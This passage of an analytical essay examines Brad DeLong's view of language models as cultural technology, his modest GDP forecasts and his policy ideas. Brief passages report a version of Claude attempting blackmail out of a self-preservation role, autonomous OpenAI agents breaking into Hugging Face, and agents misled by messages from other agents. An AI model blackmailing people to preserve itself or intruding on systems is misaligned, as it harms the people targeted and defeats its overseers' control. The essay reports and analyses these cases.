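Three days later, in *Stochastic Parrots & Subturing Minds*, he discussed the term "stochastic parrot", which critics use for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. He wrote that a model that teaches Latin may be such a parrot, but when people use it to think and learn, it "does not act as a stochastic parrot". He compared it to a book, whose marks on paper contain no mind, though an active reader can imagine the author answering questions. DeLong had changed his view of what a model can do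 for people but largely kept his view of how it works. His comparison is limited because a book can't respond to a student's particular mistake.

### Do models learn how the world works?

A reader of *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* offered an explanation for what had puzzled DeLong. The reader argues that scientific models work because a relatively small number of underlying variables can describe much of reality. In the reader's view, training discovers much the same variables that people use, so language models represent the world faithfully and can predict what people would write about it. The reader grants that learning what causes what is harder and sometimes requires experiments, but says that the internet is full of causal explanations and that a model that has absorbed them can "interpolate extrapolations".

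This objection is compatible with kernel smoothing, since it amounts to claiming that K reflects how the world is organised. The reader cites *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), in which Jha and colleagues translated one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent texts, into another's without any matched examples to learn from. This suggests that different models organise texts in similar ways. The result doesn't show that the shared organisation matches the world, because models trained on similar writing could also share its errors.

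Shalizi cites evidence on the other side, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it predicted the orbits well. But when they adapted it to predict the forces involved, it did not apply Newton's law of gravitation. It behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb that worked only for the original task. This shows that a model can predict well without learning the underlying law, although a small model trained only on orbits may be a poor guide to one also trained on physics textbooks.

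Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, criticise the whole search for such representations, arguing that researchers who try to explain models by their inner workings mistake abstractions and statistical artefacts for real things. Their argument resembles DeLong's warning against mistaking stored thought for a mind. It is a reason to be cautious about what researchers claim to find inside a model, but it can't explain why a model succeeds on a new problem.

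### Proofs and agents

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

In August Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Claude could not have retrieved this proof, because nobody had written it, but it drew on decades of research by mathematicians. A similar case involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had completed the work with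 a single prompt after hearing rumours of a method that he and a colleague had developed. These cases support DeLong's view that models work from stored human thought, and that choosing the right predecessors matters.

They also show that the word "interpolation" says little about a model's limits. If that word covers a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years, it gives no reason to expect modest results. In March Shalizi said that generative AI is not "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with the proof even though Alpöge guided the early work. The kernel picture also leaves out checking. Lean rejects an invalid step however plausible it looks, so a model can try many approaches and keep what passes. This gives the model a test of truth, which Gopnik and her colleagues found missing from training on text, but only where a computer can do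 the checking.

Agents are models that can operate other software. In May 2026, DeLong's *Bloody-Minded Software-Entity Bolshyism in the Agentosphere* treated them mainly as unreliable office tools that would become "surly time thieves" without discipline and audit trails. Two months later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* described the attack as autonomous.

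Farrell and Shalizi's *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, published in *The Economist* on 28 October, before the Riemann proof, responds to both the mathematics and the agents. They reject both the "stochastic parrot" and the "machine god", and compare models to the bards whom the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The bards recombined stock characters, phrases and scenes instead of memorising their epics, so every performance was different. A model recombines practical knowledge as well as stories in this way. An agent also sends commands to other programs and works the results into its story, so it can test a proof in Lean or attempt a hack.

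Shalizi and Farrell explain a model's bad behaviour as role play that has switched to the wrong story. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. A message from another agent can also cause bad behaviour by pushing a model into a different role.

This is a better account of agents than the library comparison because it includes feedback from the world. But it abandons much of the *Science* article's sharp distinction between large models and agents. Farrell and Shalizi's storybook acts, receives results and changes course, which meets part of that article's definition of an agent. It is still disputed whether the storybook builds models of the world, and Farrell and Shalizi's article doesn't show that it could never form new goals. The fictional origin of its actions also doesn't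 make them less harmful.

The storybook account makes the testable prediction that changing the stories in the training data should change how agents behave. Anthropic's finding about blackmail fits this prediction. But training that rewards success could also produce behaviour that no story describes, if that behaviour helps a model complete its task. Researchers could separate the two causes by training otherwise identical models on different stories and with different rewards.

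## DeLong's forecasts and policy conclusions

In *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, published on 24 June 2025, DeLong was "pretty confident" that AI would have a minimal effect on measured gross domestic product (GDP) in the short and medium run. He expected a positive but limited effect on human welfare, provided that people control their own attention and don't let others use chatbots to capture it. He thought language models would have about as much impact as the spreadsheet and far less than the microprocessor.

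DeLong did not say how many years he meant, or how large an effect would still count as minimal. He noted that a modest effect on a huge economy is still huge. His comparison with the microprocessor was a reply to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*. Thompson had treated the microprocessor as the low estimate and superintelligence as the high one, which DeLong called crazy.

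### Slow technologies and small ones

DeLong had given his reasons earlier that day in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. A general-purpose technology is one that the whole economy uses, such as steam or electricity. DeLong's main point is that these technologies take a long time to raise productivity. He cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that American factories needed nearly half a century to reorganise around the electric dynamo, an invention of the 1870s. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains arrived only in the late 1990s.

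DeLong saw the same obstacle in 2025. Every chief executive claimed to be investing in AI, but only 1% of firms described themselves as "mature" users, meaning AI had changed how they worked and made decisions. For the size of the effect, he relied on the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that existing AI could profitably automate about 5% of the tasks in the US economy and add about 1% to GDP over a decade.

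The dynamo comparison implies that language models will have a late but very large effect, while the spreadsheet comparison implies that their effect will stay small. The two posts agree about the next few years. DeLong called the longer-term transformative scenarios speculative but acknowledged that they might eventually happen.

He also proposed a "Silicon Law of Attention Conservation". If everyone can write three times as fast, everyone has three times as much to read, and only people who used to spend more than three-quarters of their time writing save any. Someone who used to write for six hours a day and read for two would now write for two and read for six, for the same total of eight hours. The rule assumes that other people triple their output while this person does not, and that this person must read all of it at the old speed, so a good filter would lower the threshold.

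Another of DeLong's examples is Amazon, which needs a website, a warehouse and a truck to sell a product. With AI it will also need a language model, server farms and AI programmers to sell the same product. Customers may enjoy talking to the site, but statisticians will record more inputs and no more output. This is a good argument that measured productivity could fall, but not that GDP would stay flat, because a new server farm counts as investment, which is part of GDP.

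DeLong thought measured gains would come if firms needed fewer workers, didn't have to hire them back to process AI-generated rubbish, and found new products that people would pay for. He expected this to happen, but slowly by the standards of financial markets.

### Prediction before chatbots

The low forecast applies mainly to chatbots. DeLong guessed that 80% of the attention paid to MAMLMs went to chatbots and only 20% to systems that classify and predict, although those systems are central to Facebook's ad-targeting business. By December 2025, in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, he was also hoping for better weather forecasts, new antibiotics, and bureaucracies that classify people individually instead of forcing them into standard categories.

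DeLong doesn't fully explain why these systems should matter more, but his account of language models suggests a reason. He thinks companies have shaped chatbots to sound plausible, whereas engineers can check a weather forecast against the weather. His main example, advertising, is awkward because he regards it as an intermediate product that helps to sell other things, so by his own reckoning better targeting would add little to GDP.

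### Who pays for the data centres

In *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences* (August 2025), DeLong described companies' spending on AI as "defensive insurance" against upstart rivals, which would explain why they spend so much if the economic gains are so small. He developed the idea in *Rashomon-AI* (March 2026), arguing that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft earn large profits because users reach the internet through their products. Another company's popular chatbot could come between them and those users, so the four companies spend whatever is needed to prevent that. Other firms mistake this spending for a sign that there is money to be made and join in.

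DeLong wrote that the largest technology companies might spend more than $500 billion on AI in 2027. A Bloomberg headline in his references already put the figure at $650 billion for 2026. He compared this spending with the benefits people were getting from it, such as faster emails and slides, help with code, and more advertising copy. He feared a crash like those of 1873 or 2008.

DeLong's test case was Chad Orzel, a physicist who is comfortable with code and spends a lot of time online but had not reorganised his work around AI. DeLong thought that if the tools were generally useful, people like Orzel would already depend on them. One professor is weak evidence, and Orzel's explanation has as much to do with his job as with the models. His administrative tasks come up rarely and require accurate numbers, so checking a model's answers takes nearly as long as producing them himself. This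 is less of a problem for programmers, who can run tests on the code a model writes.

DeLong bet that AI agents would mostly increase the power of already powerful managers whose work was largely digital, and would not upend work for most people. He did not guarantee this forecast, recalling that he had once thought Uber would probably fail because its fares didn't cover its costs. Investors paid for the losses long enough for Uber to establish itself in cities around the world.

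In May 2026 DeLong reposted an essay by the writer Dan Davies, *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, with his own introduction and notes. Davies imagines a monopolist with profits of 100 that will fall to 50 if it does nothing and to 90 if it invests in AI. The investment is worth making at any cost below 40, even though profits fall and nothing new is sold. Users get a better search engine for free, but GDP leaves out this kind of benefit beyond what people pay, which economists call "user surplus" or "consumer surplus". DeLong agreed, and wrote that he could not see anyone being able to charge consumers or businesses a lot of money for these services. But he added that the dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon had surprised him, so he might be missing something big.

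A reader of the repost accepted the argument for consumers but not for businesses, which pay for software that makes their staff more productive. Later evidence supports the reader. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that companies that develop AI models already account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. DeLong may still be right that these companies will prove poor investments, because revenue does not guarantee profit.

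DeLong's forecast for GDP has changed little since June 2025, though he left the outcome more open in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* (November 2025). There he wrote that policy might decide between a broad acceleration of productivity and another round of "attention enclosure", and that he could not see the future. His view of welfare has become more hopeful. In June 2025 he was of two minds, predicting a limited effect on welfare in one post and a "very substantial boon" in another on the same day. By November he was comparing easy access to data through ordinary language with literacy, and by the following May he thought that users could benefit massively if they kept control of their attention.

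### What the forecast needs besides the cultural view

None of this follows from calling language models a cultural technology, though Farrell and colleagues think that view implies a larger potential impact. The spreadsheet is also a way of organising information, so someone who accepts the whole *Science* article could predict an impact like that of the spreadsheet or like that of the printing press.

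DeLong's comparison of language models to the spreadsheet also depends on a judgement about their capability. In June 2025 he saw nothing to suggest that they were, or would become, complex enough to do more. That judgement is now the weakest part of his case, given the proofs and autonomous agents of 2026.

DeLong's argument about slow diffusion holds up better, because it doesn't depend on models being weak. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are "extremely bullish" about AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains the delay by comparing the tasks in an economy to links in a chain. They depend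 on one another, so the ones that machines can't yet do hold back the rest. But Jones also thinks that annual growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually removes almost all of these weak links. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect AI's effect to be small at first, but not to expect it to stay small.

DeLong's account of economic history gives another reason why a technological revolution need not speed up growth. In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession* (February 2026), he estimates that since 1875 each generation has seen about 80% of the economy become a quarter more efficient, while the other 20% has become at least five times as efficient. Together these changes double average efficiency (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2), which over 35 years is growth of about 2% a year. DeLong thinks it is now the learned professions' turn for the larger gain. By this estimate, AI could change law,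 accounting and teaching much more than the spreadsheet did and still leave growth at its usual rate.

The estimate of 1% over ten years also depends heavily on its inputs. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. If AI affects 5% of tasks and saves 15% of their cost, the gain is 0.75%. If it affects 20% of tasks, the gain is 3%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached a very different forecast by using the same formula with different inputs. The range is even wider in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work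 by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year.

DeLong's last premise, that GDP leaves out most of the value of a free service, is correct. It lets him combine a low forecast for GDP with a high one for welfare, but it also makes the welfare forecast difficult to test.

### The evidence of late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which the AI build-out and software had increased.

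A data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not its computers later do anything useful, so this growth is not evidence that AI has made anyone more productive. GDP excludes imports, so if a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that buys foreign equipment, GDP rises by $4 billion. The BEA reports that imports grew faster in the third quarter than in the second.

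Output per hour worked is a better guide to the effects of using AI. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but a single quarter is a noisy measure. Over the year to September it rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures predate the upward revision of GDP, which would probably add two or three tenths of a point to the yearly figure and bring it close to the recent average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts productivity growth at 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% a year since 2022. Productivity growth is clearly faster than in the 2010s, but it did not increase further in the year to September.

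Economists disagree about how much of the improvement is due to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies technology and productivity, argued in February 2026 that firms had moved from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". In a passage quoted by Slashdot, he estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, and cited GDP growth of 3.7% in the last quarter as support. The official figure for that quarter is now 0.2%, according to the chart in an article by Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, so part of Brynjolfsson's evidence no longer holds. Fortune (2026) reported a narrower argument from Brown, who pointed out that the output of information and communication industries had risen while their employment fell.

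Studies of the whole economy find smaller effects. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026) shows that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the overall improvement. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects earlier causes, though they think large and lasting effects are likely to come.

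DeLong's forecast therefore looks too low if it covers the building of AI. He had partly recognised this by December 2025, when he wrote that the US economy was escaping recession only because money kept flowing into data centres. If the forecast covers only the output gained by using AI, it is consistent with the evidence, but so are much higher forecasts. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about 0.1% of GDP a year. The November revision alone changed the level of GDP by about 0.2%, so an effect of that size couldn't be distinguished from ordinary corrections to the data. The figures also can't show how productive the new data centres will be once firms have reorganised around them, a stage that took factories half a century.

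### Steering through institutions

DeLong bases his policy conclusions more on his history of institutions than on the forecast. In his September 2025 essay on markets and bureaucracies as "slow AI", he writes that people can't stop the advance of algorithmic organisation but may be able to steer it. He hopes that LLMs will make bureaucracies more transparent, markets more efficient and democratic debate more inclusive. To achieve this, he wants societies to develop regulatory, ethical and democratic "reflexes" that harness new technologies and contain the damage, but he doesn't name a specific law, agency or rule.

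Farrell and colleagues offer more specific precedents. Print led to editors, peer review and libel law, while markets and democracies led to election law, deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each deals with a particular failure. Libel law lets people sue over damaging false statements, deposit insurance gives savers less reason to rush to withdraw their money, and securities regulation makes companies disclose their finances to investors. Farrell and colleagues stress that such institutions took sustained effort to build and needed continual revision.

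They don't say what the equivalents for language models would be. A counterpart to libel law might make companies liable for their chatbots' statements about people, and a counterpart to securities regulation might make them disclose their training data and safety incidents. Deposit insurance has no obvious counterpart.

In November 2025 DeLong said that policies on competition, energy and data governance would matter most, again without proposing a measure. In February 2026 the journalist Matt Yglesias said he found it hard to write about policy without knowing whether AI would level off or become superintelligent. DeLong replied that the sensible response was to invest in the ability of people a decade from now to handle their own problems. He did not say how much to spend or on what.

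### Owners, authors and attention

DeLong's concern about who profits from the writing that models are trained on follows from the cultural view. In Farrell and colleagues' economic account, writers want cheap distribution, distributors want cheap writing, and a few companies that own models trained on almost everything can take most of the gains.

Other scholars have turned this concern into proposals. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, consider how to compensate the creators whose work companies use to train models. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) recommends organisations that would represent large groups of information producers and negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and permitted uses, much as a trade union negotiates over wages. DeLong has explained why such arrangements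 might be fair, but he hasn't endorsed one.

DeLong's most concrete proposal, made in December 2025, is that people build their own AI tools to stop companies from harvesting their attention. He later called such tools "information butlers". One could, for example, sort a user's news feed and remove whatever exists only to keep the user scrolling. DeLong thinks good language models will soon run on people's own devices, which would make these tools practical.

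DeLong's proposal for an information butler conflicts with his account of the data-centre boom, in which platforms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to stop anything from coming between them and their users. The platforms could refuse the butler access to their services or give away a version that serves their own interests. His remedy would probably need a law forcing platforms to let outside software act for their users, a specific form of the competition policy he mentions only in general terms.

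### Policy for agents

DeLong is brief about the dangers of AI agents. In his reply to Yglesias, he called himself a "Gopnikist" and wrote that AI systems are "our tools, not our masters", and not adversaries that will outthink and dominate people. His conclusions rely most heavily on the cultural view on this question, because he offers little other evidence against such a takeover. Farrell and colleagues are more cautious, granting that people might debate how to deal with future agents, but they treat this as separate from the effects of present models.

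People who want policy specifically for agents can accept much of DeLong's economics. Jones, who expects weak links to slow growth for decades, still takes catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons seriously, and thinks reducing them requires resources. Jones joined Anthropic in June 2026, after finishing the article, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting AI companies. Slow diffusion delays economic gains because millions of firms have to change how they work. It gives much less protection against an attack, which may need only one group of capable agents, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

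The historical precedents are also less reassuring here. The United States introduced deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, after thousands of banks had failed. Societies can learn this way when they survive their mistakes and have time to correct them. People who fear agents want some protections beforehand, such as tests before release, limits on what agents can access, and a dependable way to stop them. DeLong has asked for discipline and audit trails for office agents, which would provide some of this protection, but he presented them as good management rather than public policy.
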